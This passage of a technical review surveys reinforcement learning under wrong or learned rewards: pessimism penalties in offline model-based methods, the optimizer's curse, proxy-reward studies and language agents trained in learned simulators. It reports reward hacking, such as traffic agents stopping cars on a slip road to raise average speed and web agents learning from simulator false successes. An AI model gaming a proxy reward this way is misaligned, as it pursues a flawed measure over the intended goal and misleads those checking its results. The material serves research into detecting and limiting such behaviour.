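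$$J(\hat\pi) \ge \tilde J(\hat\pi) \ge \tilde J(\pi) \ge J(\pi) - 2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi).$$

Uncertainty is low under the policy that gathered the data, so the agent should perform about as well as that policy or better. In practice, the networks' uncertainty estimates don't guarantee this, and Yu and colleagues tuned λ by hand.

MOPO averaged about 37 on 12 datasets from D4RL, a standard offline benchmark where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. MBPO, the agent MOPO builds on, has no penalty and averaged 24. MOPO scored higher than MBPO on 11 of the 12 datasets.

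The policy could still learn new behaviour with the penalty. In another test, the data came from a cheetah learning to run, but the new reward also favoured jumping. MOPO's return was 4,017, compared with 2,971 for MBPO and 1,809 for the best episode in the data.

### Stopping at the edge of the data

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) instead classifies each action in each state as known or unknown. The agent compares the next states that four networks predict, and treats the action as unknown if any two predictions differ by more than a set threshold. In the model, every unknown action leads to a stop state called HALT, where the agent receives a large negative reward forever. Unlike MOPO's agent, MOReL's agent therefore cannot take a few risky steps and return to familiar states.

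Kidambi and colleagues assumed that the reward function was known, so their experiments tested only protection against transition errors. Without the stop state, the agent learned well at first, but on three of the four robots its real return could fall quickly after a few hundred policy updates. With the stop state, learning was nearly steady, and the return in the model never rose far above the real return.

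*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses nearly the same method, ending the imagined episode at an unreliable step and giving zero reward from then on. Like predicting zero reward for unfamiliar states, this is pessimistic only in tasks where the agent could otherwise earn positive rewards.

### Training on zero, random and negated rewards

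Li and colleagues replaced the recorded rewards with zeros, random values between 0 and 1, or the true rewards with their signs reversed, so the errors were in the training targets rather than in a model's predictions. They trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms on dozens of datasets.

The table shows D4RL scores for one of the algorithms, ATAC, which is provably pessimistic. The hopper is a one-legged robot that has to move forward without falling. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy, "medium-replay" data from throughout that policy's training, and "medium-expert" data from both a partly trained policy and an expert. Cloning means copying the recorded actions without using rewards.

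| Dataset | Cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random policy | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Walker, medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
| Cheetah, medium | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
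| Cheetah, medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| Cheetah, expert | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

On the hopper's random and medium data, all three wrong rewards led to higher scores than the true one. Part of this advantage came from a change to the data. For the wrong rewards, Li and colleagues removed the recorded steps on which the hopper or walker fell, because otherwise an agent could stay within the data by falling. When they removed the same steps but kept the true reward, ATAC's score on the random data rose from 5.6 to 18.8. On the medium data it rose only from 84.8 to 88.1, still below the scores with wrong rewards.

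CQL, a popular offline algorithm, scored 81.4 on the walker's medium data with the true reward and between 1 and 15 with the wrong rewards. In the same check, with the true reward but the falls removed, it scored 2.1, so the wrong rewards cannot be the main reason for its low scores.

Li and colleagues also ran 15 robot manipulation tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. ATAC and PSPI, another provably pessimistic algorithm, usually succeeded about as often as cloning or more often, whatever the reward. On a peg-insertion task, ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with the true reward and 83% to 92% with the wrong ones, compared with 58% for cloning. On a drawer-opening task, ATAC's success rate fell from 72% to 35% with zero rewards, while cloning reached 88%.

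For each dataset and each kind of reward, the researchers chose the strength of pessimism that gave the best true score. Someone with only wrong rewards could not make that choice, so the results show what pessimistic agents can achieve with this tuning rather than without it. None of the five algorithms learns a world model. Li and colleagues extend their theory to MOReL and to a version of MOPO that learns its rewards, but did not run either with wrong rewards.

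### How the penalty becomes a constraint

Li and colleagues explain the result through what they call a survival instinct, a tendency to stay within the data over the long run:

1. The agent assumes that any action missing from the data leads to a very low return.
2. If the assumed loss is large enough, every policy that would leave the data looks worse than every policy that stays.
3. The agent uses the recorded rewards only to choose among the policies that stay.
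4. If all of those policies are good, even a reversed reward leads to a good choice.

In effect, the agent solves the constrained problem

$$\max_\pi V^\pi_{\tilde r} \quad\text{subject to}\quad V^\pi_c \le 0.$$

Here $V^\pi_{\tilde r}$ is the policy's return under the recorded reward, and $V^\pi_c$ is its return under a cost c that is 1 for state-action pairs absent from the data and 0 otherwise. The cost is never negative, so the constraint means the policy only takes state-action pairs that appear in the data.

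The penalty is a large reward error, but it underestimates rewards only outside the data. According to the bound on the agent's loss, this does no harm if the best policy stays inside the data, which Li and colleagues assume. The penalty must be very large to act as a constraint. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, an agent's estimated return could rise by almost 100 if it leaves the data, and the proof for MOPO requires a penalty on that scale. A penalty tuned for a good score may be much smaller.

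Step 4 depends on the data. Li and colleagues call the data 1/ε-positively biased, where ε is the largest loss in true return, compared with the best policy, among all policies that solve the constrained problem for any of the wrong rewards considered. The bias is infinite if the data come only from an optimal policy, because copying that policy is the only way to stay within the data. An expert who occasionally takes very bad actions can remove the bias, because the data then include those actions.

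Another source of positive bias is length bias, where longer recorded episodes come closer to the best return. A hopper's episode ends when it falls, so its longest episodes tend to be its best. An agent that tries to stay within the data learns not to fall, even if it isn't rewarded for staying upright.

To estimate the bias in practice, Li and colleagues train an agent on each wrong reward, measure the true returns, and compute

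$$\frac{\hat J^*}{\max\{\hat J^* - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}}, J_{\text{negated}}),\,0\}},$$

where $\hat J^*$ is an estimate of the best possible return. If that is a score of 100, ATAC's results give 11.8 for the hopper's medium data and 1.7 for the cheetah's medium-expert data. The estimate also depends on the algorithm. On the hopper's medium-expert data, ATAC gives 10.4 and PSPI only 2.4, because PSPI did poorly with random rewards. Li and colleagues suspect that they tuned PSPI with too few runs in that case.

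### A key, some lava and a reversed reward

A small grid world illustrates the mechanism. An agent has 20 steps to reach a key, which gives a reward of 1, while avoiding lava, which gives a penalty of 1. Every other step gives a penalty of 0.01 until the agent reaches the key, where it can stay without penalty. The data contain 100 copies of the best route and 400 copies of a route that touches the lava. Each recording stops when the agent touches lava but continues to the 20-step limit if it reaches the key.

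Behavior cloning follows the most common route in the data, which leads into the lava, and earns −1.19. A pessimistic algorithm called PEVI earns 0.92, the highest possible return, whether it uses the true reward or any of the three wrong ones.

PEVI subtracts $\beta/\sqrt{n}$ from the reward for an action that appears n times in the data at that step. It gives any state with no recorded next action the lowest possible return, minus β for each remaining step and minus 1 more. Suppose β = 1, the two routes separate at once, and the bad route touches the lava on its fifth step. With zero rewards, the values are as follows:

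- The route to the key has data for all 20 steps. Each step carries a penalty of $1/\sqrt{100}$, or 0.1, so the total is −2.
- The route to the lava has five steps with a penalty of $1/\sqrt{400}$, or 0.05, each. The data then stop with 15 steps left, which adds −16, for a total of −16.25.

The agent goes to the key even though it receives no reward for doing so. Reversing the true reward makes the lava worth 1 and the key −1, but the totals become about −2.9 for the key and −16.2 for the lava, so the agent still goes to the key.

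Cloning fails here, even though every action it copies is in the data, because it does not account for the data ending at the lava. The result also depends on how the researchers collected the data. If the agent in some recorded episodes had wandered safely for all 20 steps without finding the key, training with zero rewards would not have favored finding the key over wandering.

### When the data do not protect the agent

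Falling does not end the cheetah's episodes, so they all last 1,000 steps and there is no length bias. On the medium-expert data, ATAC scored 91.5 with the true reward but at most 46.4 with the wrong ones, below the 67.9 for cloning. Those data contain many ways of moving, with scores from near zero to near 100, and the agent can follow any of them and stay within the data. On the medium data, the wrong rewards produced scores close to those of cloning, so the agent mostly repeated what it had seen. The expert data are an exception, because an agent can score well there by staying close to the expert's behavior.

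Medium-replay data cause a different problem. The hopper and the walker can fall, but these datasets contain behaviour from many stages of training, so an agent has many ways to survive. On the hopper's data, PSPI scored 101.4 with the true reward and between 31 and 47 with the wrong rewards. Under the wrong rewards, the hopper still stayed up for almost the full 1,000 steps but had not learned to move forward quickly.

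Diverse data therefore help an agent when its reward is good but can hurt it when the reward is bad. The shared dataset in the 2020 study was also diverse, its episodes were of equal length, and the planner had no penalty for going outside the data. The agents probably had little of this protection against wrong rewards, which fits the mostly negative offline correlations.

Medical records can also lack this protection. *medR* (2026), which studies treatment decisions in intensive care, reports that rewarding only survival gave the lowest return on both sepsis and ventilation tasks. Survival is a noisy measure of which actions were good, because a robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very ill one may die despite the best care.

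A test with simulated labelling mistakes was more encouraging. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) trained an offline agent to follow patients' preferences and reversed the preference reward in varying shares of the data. Performance deteriorated seriously only when the reward was reversed in all of the data. The paper suggests that pessimism limited the damage but does not isolate its effect, and the remaining correct labels may also have helped.

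The survival instinct can also work against a correct reward. If the data contain only bad behavior, a pessimistic agent will stick to it however carefully someone relabels the rewards. Li and colleagues warn that social biases in a dataset could persist in the same way.

They also tested whether the instinct can keep an agent safe. They removed every unsafe step from 16 datasets and trained ordinary offline agents on the rest. ATAC stayed within the safety limit on nine of the 16 tasks, but on the four tasks that involve moving in a circle, its safety cost was about three to six times the limit.

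### Why this does not carry over to online learning

The same caution can prevent an online agent from ever discovering a better reward. Without that caution, nothing keeps the agent near good behaviour, so a wrong reward can lead to any behaviour.

*SR-Reward* (2025) learns a reward from expert demonstrations. An online agent that used this reward to learn the cheetah task did notably worse than an agent with the true reward. As it explored, the online agent visited states far from the demonstrations, where the learned reward had no data.

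### Penalties that are too strong

A penalty can also leave an offline agent worse than cloning. On the hopper's medium-expert data, MOPO scored 23.7, its unpenalised counterpart 56.0 and cloning 111.9. MOReL, which is also pessimistic, reached 108.7 on the same task, so the problem may be the form or size of MOPO's penalty rather than pessimism itself. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) notes that such penalties depend on uncertainty estimates, which often reduce performance when they are inaccurate.

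In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) asked whether the penalty is necessary. Their simplest example has two options and no transitions to predict, so only reward errors matter. The first option gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. The second does not appear in the data, and the predictions of an ensemble of reward models differ about ten times as much for it as for the first. With a strong enough penalty, the agent always picks the first option, even if the second always gives a reward of 1.

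The agent NEUBAY has no penalty. It trains in 100 world models that all fit the data and learns a policy with memory that maximises the average return across them. When it meets the two options, it briefly tries the unfamiliar one and then settles on whichever gives more reward. If the unfamiliar option is worse, trying it loses a little reward. The advantage depends on the agent learning from what happens after deployment, which a fixed choice between the options does not allow.

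NEUBAY averaged 80.1 on 12 D4RL datasets with walking and running robots, against 83.6 for the best pessimistic method. It did much worse in mazes with sparse rewards, scoring 28.8 against 64.9. The maze figures in the table leave out two tasks on which the agent scored zero. Ni and colleagues then added a penalty to NEUBAY and varied its strength.

| Penalty weight | D4RL robots | NeoRL robots | Mazes |
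|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 43.2 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 12.0 |

A small penalty made little difference to average scores on the D4RL robots, but a large one clearly lowered them. Large penalties made results significantly worse on six of eight low-quality datasets, where the best actions are rare. The comparison somewhat favours having no penalty, because Ni and colleagues had tuned the agent's other settings without one. The averages also obscure large gains on some datasets. For example, adding a penalty raised the score on the hopper's medium data from 54.2 to 105.8.

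Penalties may help partly by correcting the value function rather than the world model. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gave existing penalty methods the true dynamics, which removed the transition error and so the penalty. The methods then failed completely on most tasks. Ni and colleagues argue that short imagined rollouts rely too heavily on the value function's estimate of later rewards, which tends to be too high. Rollouts of several hundred steps rely more on predicted rewards, which were less biased in their tests.

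NEUBAY still limits its rollouts as a precaution, by ending each one when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the data. When Ni and colleagues lowered this limit so that 10% of the recorded steps exceeded it, most rollouts became too short, the value estimates rose far above the real returns, and the average score on the D4RL robots fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

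## Overestimated rewards and how optimisation finds them

A reward model can be right on average and still mislead an agent, because the agent acts on the highest of many predicted returns, which is usually an overestimate.

### Why the best-looking plan is usually overrated

Suppose a planner compares N action sequences that would all earn the same true return. Each predicted return has an independent error, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The planner picks the highest prediction, which here is simply the one with the largest error. By a formula in *Decision System Engineering* (2026), that prediction is too high by an average of

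$$\sigma\, m_N,$$

where $m_N$ is the expected largest value among N draws from a standard bell curve. The last column of the table changes the example slightly. One plan is now truly better than all the others by σ, and the column gives the chance that the planner picks it.

| Plans compared | Average overestimate if all are equally good | Chance of picking the one better plan |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5σ | 34% |
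| 100 | 2.5σ | 8% |
| 1,000 | 3.2σ | 1.7% |

No single prediction is biased, but picking the highest turns random errors into a systematic overestimate. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse.

A larger search usually finds more good plans too, which the last column leaves out. If true returns vary between plans as much as the errors do, the best-looking of 100 plans is overrated by about 1.8σ, but its true return is also about 1.8σ above average, compared with 2.5σ for the best plan available. With 1,000 plans, the chosen plan's true return rises to about 2.3σ above average. Random errors of the same size everywhere therefore make a search less effective but not harmful.

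The danger is greater when the model predicts the rewards of some plans much less accurately than others. *Decision System Engineering* gives the example of ten bidders for an item worth the same to all of them. A bidder with a perfect estimate wins only if the other nine all estimate too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions. In the same way, a planner will rarely choose a familiar plan with an accurate reward prediction over nine equally good plans with uncertain predictions.

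Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, prove a related result for planning with a world model. If the errors average zero for every plan in a fixed set, the expected overestimate of the chosen plan is an upper bound on the expected loss from choosing it. This follows from the loss inequality, because the error on the best plan averages to zero.

Qu and colleagues also tested a planner in CARLA, a driving simulator, by adding it to a policy that imitates an expert driver. The planner compared 135 plans in each of two rounds. The imitator's own plan was always among them, so the best plan in each round was at least as good by the planner's estimate. The actual driving score did not improve (0.620 with the planner and 0.647 without, not a significant difference), and the car ran 5.7 red lights per 100 km instead of 1.3. Overestimated returns are a likely cause, although the experiment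 does not separate their effect from that of the limits of the search. Subtracting a penalty for predicted collisions raised the score to 0.702.

### More search and longer plans

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, tested when a larger search helps. Their planners, like those used with LeWorldModel, aim for a goal image, so the score is a distance rather than a learned reward. The same selection problem still arises. Such a planner can fail because it never tries a good plan or because the model scores a bad plan too well. To tell these failures apart, the researchers had the planner score a plan they knew would work.

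On PushT, the block-pushing task, the planner usually failed because it had not tried a good enough plan. Quadrupling the number of plans in each round raised success from 62 to 70 of 96 tasks with the world model DINO-WM. On robot tasks from Meta-World, errors in the same model caused all 67 failures. The larger search found plans with better predicted scores on 108 of 112 tasks, but success fell from 45 tasks to 43. With a second world model, success on the robot tasks rose from 27 to 34, a change small enough to be chance.

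In a further analysis, Jia and colleagues gave the planner more plans to choose from, all from the same source as before. This raised success from 47% to 63% on the robot tasks where DINO-WM ranked plans best, but lowered it from 42% to 32% on those where it ranked them worst. They then reduced the numerical precision of the PushT models and changed nothing else. Misjudged plans caused less than a third of DINO-WM's failures on the development tasks at full precision, and all of them at the lowest precision. This is good evidence that model error, rather than something about the task, determines whether more search helps.

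Longer imagined rollouts can also increase the overestimate. Suppose each predicted reward has an error with a spread of σ, and rewards are summed without discounting. Over 16 steps, independent errors partly cancel, so the total error has a spread of 4σ. If a plan stays in one state for all 16 steps, the same error is added each time, and the spread is 16σ. The best-looking of 100 equally good plans would be overrated by about 10σ if the errors are independent and 40σ if they repeat. A search over both kinds of plan will therefore tend to pick one that stays in an overestimated state. Longer rollouts can still be worthwhile, because real differences between plans also add up.

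### Frozen and updated reward models

Suppose a model predicts rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 for options A, B and C, whose true rewards are 0.4, 0.8 and 1. If the model is frozen, the agent chooses A every time and earns a total reward of 400 in 1,000 choices. If the agent corrects the prediction for an option after trying it, it chooses A once, switches to B and earns 799.6. The agent doesn't try C in either case, because the model underestimates its reward.

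If the model had predicted 1.1 for C, this overestimate would have led both agents to the best option. Overestimates are still far riskier in a frozen model, where an error like the one for A is never corrected.

*Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a task in which overestimation can help or hurt. An agent can go right along a hallway, incurring a penalty, to reach a possible prize. It can succeed just by overestimating the value of going right. With a discount factor of 0.85, however, the prize no longer makes up for the penalty, and the best policy is to go left forever. In that setting, an agent that always relied on its neural network model sometimes went right and lost reward, while agents that used their models selectively learned to go left.

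Ibarz and colleagues (2018), cited in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), trained agents to play Atari games using a frozen reward predictor. In three games, the agents eventually reached high predicted scores but low real ones.

Qu and colleagues compared frozen and updated models of reward and collision risk. After offline training, their planner drove for a million steps, about 28 hours of simulated time. In one version, they used the new data to update only the transition model. In another, they also updated the reward and collision-risk models.

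| Models updated while driving | Driving score | Vehicle collisions per 100 km | Pedestrian collisions per 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.702 | 28.3 | 12.7 |
| Transitions | 0.719 | 22.7 | 14.7 |
| Transitions, rewards and risk | 0.768 | 20.6 | 8.8 |

Only the full update improved the driving score significantly. The experiment does not show how much of the gain came from rewards, because the reward and risk models changed together and each version had only one training run. The score did not improve in two towns where the agent had never driven during training, so the new data seem to have corrected errors mainly in the places where they were collected.

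Correcting a reward model too quickly makes the planner's objective shift with every update. Qu and colleagues therefore plan with a slowly moving average of the reward model. By their analysis, this average lags a steadily changing model by about 37 rounds of 256 steps, or 16 minutes of driving. The planner can keep optimising for an overestimated reward during part of that lag.

### A wrong target that new data cannot correct

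New data cannot correct a poor proxy reward, because each new record contains the same error. Pan and colleagues studied nine such proxies in four environments: traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. They made the agents more capable, mainly by making their networks 100 to 10,000 times larger, and measured the true reward.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy reward | Did the true reward fall? | Was there a sudden change? |
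|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short journeys | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Penalises harm to health too little | No | No |
| Pandemic | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | No | No |
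| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | No | No |
| Glucose | Measures health risk instead of the patient's costs | Yes | No |

In one traffic task, the agent controls cars that join a motorway, and the proxy reward is the average speed of all cars. Agents with small networks merged their cars and slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with networks above a certain size stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the motorway no longer had to slow down, but it made the stopped cars' journeys extremely long.

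Such sudden changes make tests on weaker agents a poor guide to stronger ones. Pan and colleagues tried to detect the harmful policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each detector they report did little better than guessing on at least one of five tasks.

Training on a proxy sometimes lowered the true reward even when the two were strongly correlated, and they were positively correlated in most of the cases that Pan and colleagues tested. However, four of the nine proxies did no harm as networks grew. For example, when Riverraid agents were trained to survive without shooting, those with larger networks survived longer and scored more points.

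### When a correlated proxy is safe to optimise

Correlation depends on which states and actions go into it, and optimisation changes them. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore measure it on the behaviour of a base policy, such as typical human driving, and ask how far a new policy can safely depart from it. If the correlation there is r, they prove that

$$G_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\Big(G_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

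Each G is the new policy's gain in average reward over the base policy, in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far the new policy departs from the base policy. It is the average ratio of the new policy's occupancy of each state and action to the base policy's, minus 1, where the average is taken over the new policy's behaviour.

Suppose the correlation r is 0.9 and the proxy reward rises by one standard deviation. If the ratio averages 3, then χ² is 2 and the true reward must rise by at least 0.43 standard deviations. An increase in true reward is no longer guaranteed once χ² reaches about 5.3, or about 1.3 if r is 0.5.

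Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, considered every true reward with the given correlation and worked out the worst one for the agent. Their bound is

$$G_{\text{true}} \ge r\,G_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - G_{\text{proxy}}^2}.$$

In the example with χ² = 2, the newer bound guarantees a gain of 0.46 instead of 0.43. Both bounds fall to zero at the same χ², so the newer one guarantees a larger gain but does not allow a larger departure from the base policy. Neither bound covers a policy that does something the base policy never does, because the correlation contains no information about rewards there.

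Laidlaw and colleagues tested their approach in five environments. The table gives the true reward (higher is better), in thousands for traffic and glucose.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty for departure | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
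| Proxy, χ² penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested | 8.54 |

In every environment, optimising the proxy without a penalty gave a far worse result than the base policy, while adding the penalty on occupancy gave a better result than the base policy. However, the researchers chose the penalty's strength by looking at the true reward, which a designer usually cannot do.

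The third row uses the standard method for language models, a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies' choices of action. It failed on the glucose task because slightly smaller doses of insulin at each step add up to very different glucose levels. For a language model that gives a single response, limiting actions and limiting occupancy are equivalent.

A KL penalty can also fail if the reward errors are occasionally enormous. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that some policies can then earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward while being no more useful than the base policy. For example, suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x². A policy that shifts 1% of its answers to ones with errors above 10,000 raises its average proxy reward by at least 100, at a KL divergence of only 0.13. If those errors are above a million,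 the reward rises by at least 10,000, but the divergence is still only 0.22. The chi-squared divergence is about 10,000 even in the first case, so a chi-squared penalty would be much harder to evade.

When errors are normally distributed, the KL divergence needed to reach an error of size x grows roughly with x², so a policy must diverge much further to exploit extreme errors. More generally, Kwa and colleagues proved that if large errors are rare enough, loosening the KL penalty can make the best policy as useful as desired. The reward models they measured were consistent with this safer case, so their work is mainly a warning about future sources of reward.

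Low training error does not remove the need to limit how far a policy departs from the data. Jiang constructed a deterministic task for models that learn by replaying recorded actions and predicting the rewards. The data contain each step of a policy at least half as often as the policy takes it, but the number of recordings needed to detect that a model misjudges the policy can still grow exponentially with the length of the task. This is because an error may depend on a whole sequence of actions. For example, a particular sequence of 20 choices between two actions appears about once in a million random recordings. If a model is wrong only about that sequence, its average error is tiny, but a planner that prefers the sequence will encounter the error every time.

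### Relabelling, ensembles and early stopping

If the error lies in a learned reward and not in its target, people can correct it by labelling the agent's new behaviour. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured how well this works over four rounds. In each round, a language model answered 1,000 prompts, a large reward model judged the answers in place of humans, and a much smaller reward model learned from those judgements. The language model then trained on the small model's rewards.

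In the first round, the true reward fell sharply and became negative once the language model had moved far enough from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at similar distances. Training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds worked best. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small gap between predicted and true reward remained after the fourth.

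The language model got the best results when it started afresh in each round. When it continued from the previous round's policy, it did not recover from its early mistakes, and its average true reward was zero or lower in the third and fourth rounds.

Collecting new data to cover a known weakness can also help. Qu and colleagues' driving data contained few collisions with pedestrians, so they collected 6.5 million more steps, many with pedestrians stepping into the road, and retrained the system. Pedestrian collisions fell from 8.8 to 5.5 per 100 km. But the car also became more cautious and got stuck in 11.0% of episodes instead of 6.6%, so the overall driving score did not improve significantly.

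Another remedy is to average the predictions of several reward models. If five models had independent errors of equal size, averaging them would reduce the overestimate for the best of 100 plans from 2.5σ to 1.1σ. But models trained on similar data make similar errors. If half of the error variance is common to all five, the overestimate falls only to 1.9σ, and adding more models cannot bring it below 1.8σ.

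The measured benefits of ensembles are mixed. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, averaging the reward models from successive rounds was not clearly better than using the latest one when each had 70 million parameters. With 160 million parameters, using either the average or the lowest of the models' predictions did much better than using the latest model, and came close to training one model on all the labels. Liu and colleagues found that an ensemble improved a language model's true reward only slightly over its starting policy, and that their own method gave a better worst-case result.

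The evidence for early stopping is less direct. In one of Pan and colleagues' Riverraid experiments, the proxy and true rewards rose together at first, but further training lowered the true reward. The proxy in this experiment gives too little weight to smooth movement, and it did no harm when the researchers varied network size. The collapse in Wolf and colleagues' first round also suggests that stopping sooner would have helped. The proxy or predicted reward did not show when to stop in either case, so someone has to check the true reward during training, at least on a sample, and often enough to catch a sudden fall.

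## Wrong rewards when language agents train in learned simulators

Checking a language agent's true reward during training can be slow, because each attempt must load real pages or run real programs. In 2026, several research groups therefore trained such agents in a simulator that is itself a language model. The simulator takes the agent's action and generates the page or message that would follow. It finally predicts whether the agent succeeded, and that prediction serves as the reward. The agent learns from imagined episodes, as Dreamer does, but here the world model predicts text.

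Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?*, trained agents for WebShop, a mock online shop with 1,000 products. One task asks for gray women's shorts in a medium size, with an elastic closure and faux fur, for less than $60. The agent has 15 actions to search, choose options and buy, and it succeeds only if its purchase meets every requirement. The agent and the simulator it trains in are both versions of the seven-billion-parameter language model Qwen2.5. The real environment is the WebShop program, so the researchers could replay an agent's actions there to see which of the simulator's success labels were wrong.

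### How one wrong label changes eight scores

The agents learned by group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs no value function. The agent makes several attempts at the same task, here eight, and GRPO compares each attempt with the others. If attempt i has reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where μ is the mean reward of the group and σ its standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero.

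Suppose six attempts really succeed and two fail, but the simulator labels one of the failures a success. Counting all attempts equally, the advantages are as follows:

| Attempts | Advantage with the simulator's labels | Advantage with the true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Six real successes | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| One failure labelled a success | 0.38 | −1.73 |
| One failure labelled correctly | −2.65 | −1.73 |

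The single wrong label changes all eight advantages because it changes the mean and spread of the rewards. It also reverses the sign of the mislabelled attempt's advantage, so training reinforces a failed attempt.

Mao and colleagues found a real case with the same pattern. The task was to buy a 3.5-ounce product for meat or seafood, and the simulator counted an attempt that ended with a children's protein shake as a success. Correcting that label moved the attempt's advantage from 0.24 to −1.64. These figures differ from those in the example because their version of GRPO gives longer attempts more weight in the mean and spread.

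Mislabelling every attempt in a group can affect training less than mislabelling one, because only differences within the group matter. In the task with the shorts, the simulator labelled all eight attempts successes, but all eight failed in the real shop. Every advantage is zero with either set of labels, so correcting them changes nothing. Shared errors similarly cancelled when Ariq and Ahmad ranked policies.

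GRPO is also sensitive to the spacing of rewards, unlike a planner that only ranks its options. If three attempts have true rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1, the middle one is above the average of 0.6. If the simulator gives them 0, 0.2 and 1, the order is the same, but the middle attempt is below the average of 0.4, so training makes it less likely.

### Training in the simulator, the real shop or both

Mao and colleagues trained agents for 150 updates, each using 16 groups of eight attempts, and tested them on 200 tasks in the real shop. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

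| Training | Update 90 | Update 120 | Update 150 | Groups in the real shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real shop only | 66.0 | 65.0 | 63.5 | 2,400 |
| Simulator only | 41.5 | 51.5 | 56.5 | 0 |
| Random half in each | 53.0 | 59.0 | 61.0 | 1,200 |
| 75 real updates, then simulator | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.5 | 1,200 |
| 30 real updates, then random half in each | 59.5 | 52.5 | 68.5 | 1,440 |
| 30 real updates, then a rising real share | 62.5 | 63.0 | 67.0 | 1,440 |

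The mixtures that began with 30 real updates ended up performing better than both pure methods, and they ran 40% fewer groups in the real shop than the agent trained only there. In one task, the agents from both pure methods found the right phone accessory but never selected its style. The best mixed agent found the same product, selected the style and completed the task.

The ranking of the schedules is uncertain, though. With 200 test tasks, a success rate near 60% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and each schedule had only one training run. The best mixture scored 52.5% at update 120 and 68.5% 30 updates later. With the same amount of real interaction (1,440 groups, reached by update 90), the agent trained only in the real shop scored 66.0%, 2.5 points below the best mixture.

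### False successes multiply during training

To measure the simulator's errors, the researchers had each of nine saved agents attempt 128 tasks in the simulator, eight times per task. They then replayed all 9,216 attempts in the real shop. The simulator had mislabelled 4.4% to 14.0% of the attempts, depending on the agent. Of the 1,152 groups of eight attempts by one agent at one task, 434 contained at least one wrong label, and in 422 of these the errors changed the advantages. In each of the other 12, all eight labels were wrong in the same direction.

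Most of the errors were false successes, which are simulated purchases that fail in the real shop. For the agent trained only in the simulator, they rose from 37 per 1,024 attempts at update 30 to 131 at update 75, while false failures rose only from 8 to 12. Model exploitation would produce this pattern, since training makes overrated attempts more likely. But part of the increase may have come simply from the agent completing more purchases, which would give it more chances to produce a false success.

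Training in the simulator still raised the agent's real success rate, from 29.5% at update 30 to 56.5% at update 150. An agent can therefore exploit some of a simulator's errors while also learning useful behaviour from it.

### What happened when only the rewards changed

Mao and colleagues changed reward error on its own, which the 2020 study of image-based agents did not do. They took one agent at update 150 and continued training it in two separate runs with the same simulated pages, using real rewards in one and simulated rewards in the other. After 30 more updates, the agent with real rewards completed 60.0% of the test tasks, and the agent with simulated rewards completed 51.0%.

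They also continued training an agent that had spent 75 updates in the simulator, and corrected some of the labels in a random half of the groups:

| Labels corrected | Success at update 150 |
|---|---|
| None | 45.0% |
| False failures | 52.5% |
| False successes and false failures | 55.0% |
| False successes | 60.5% |

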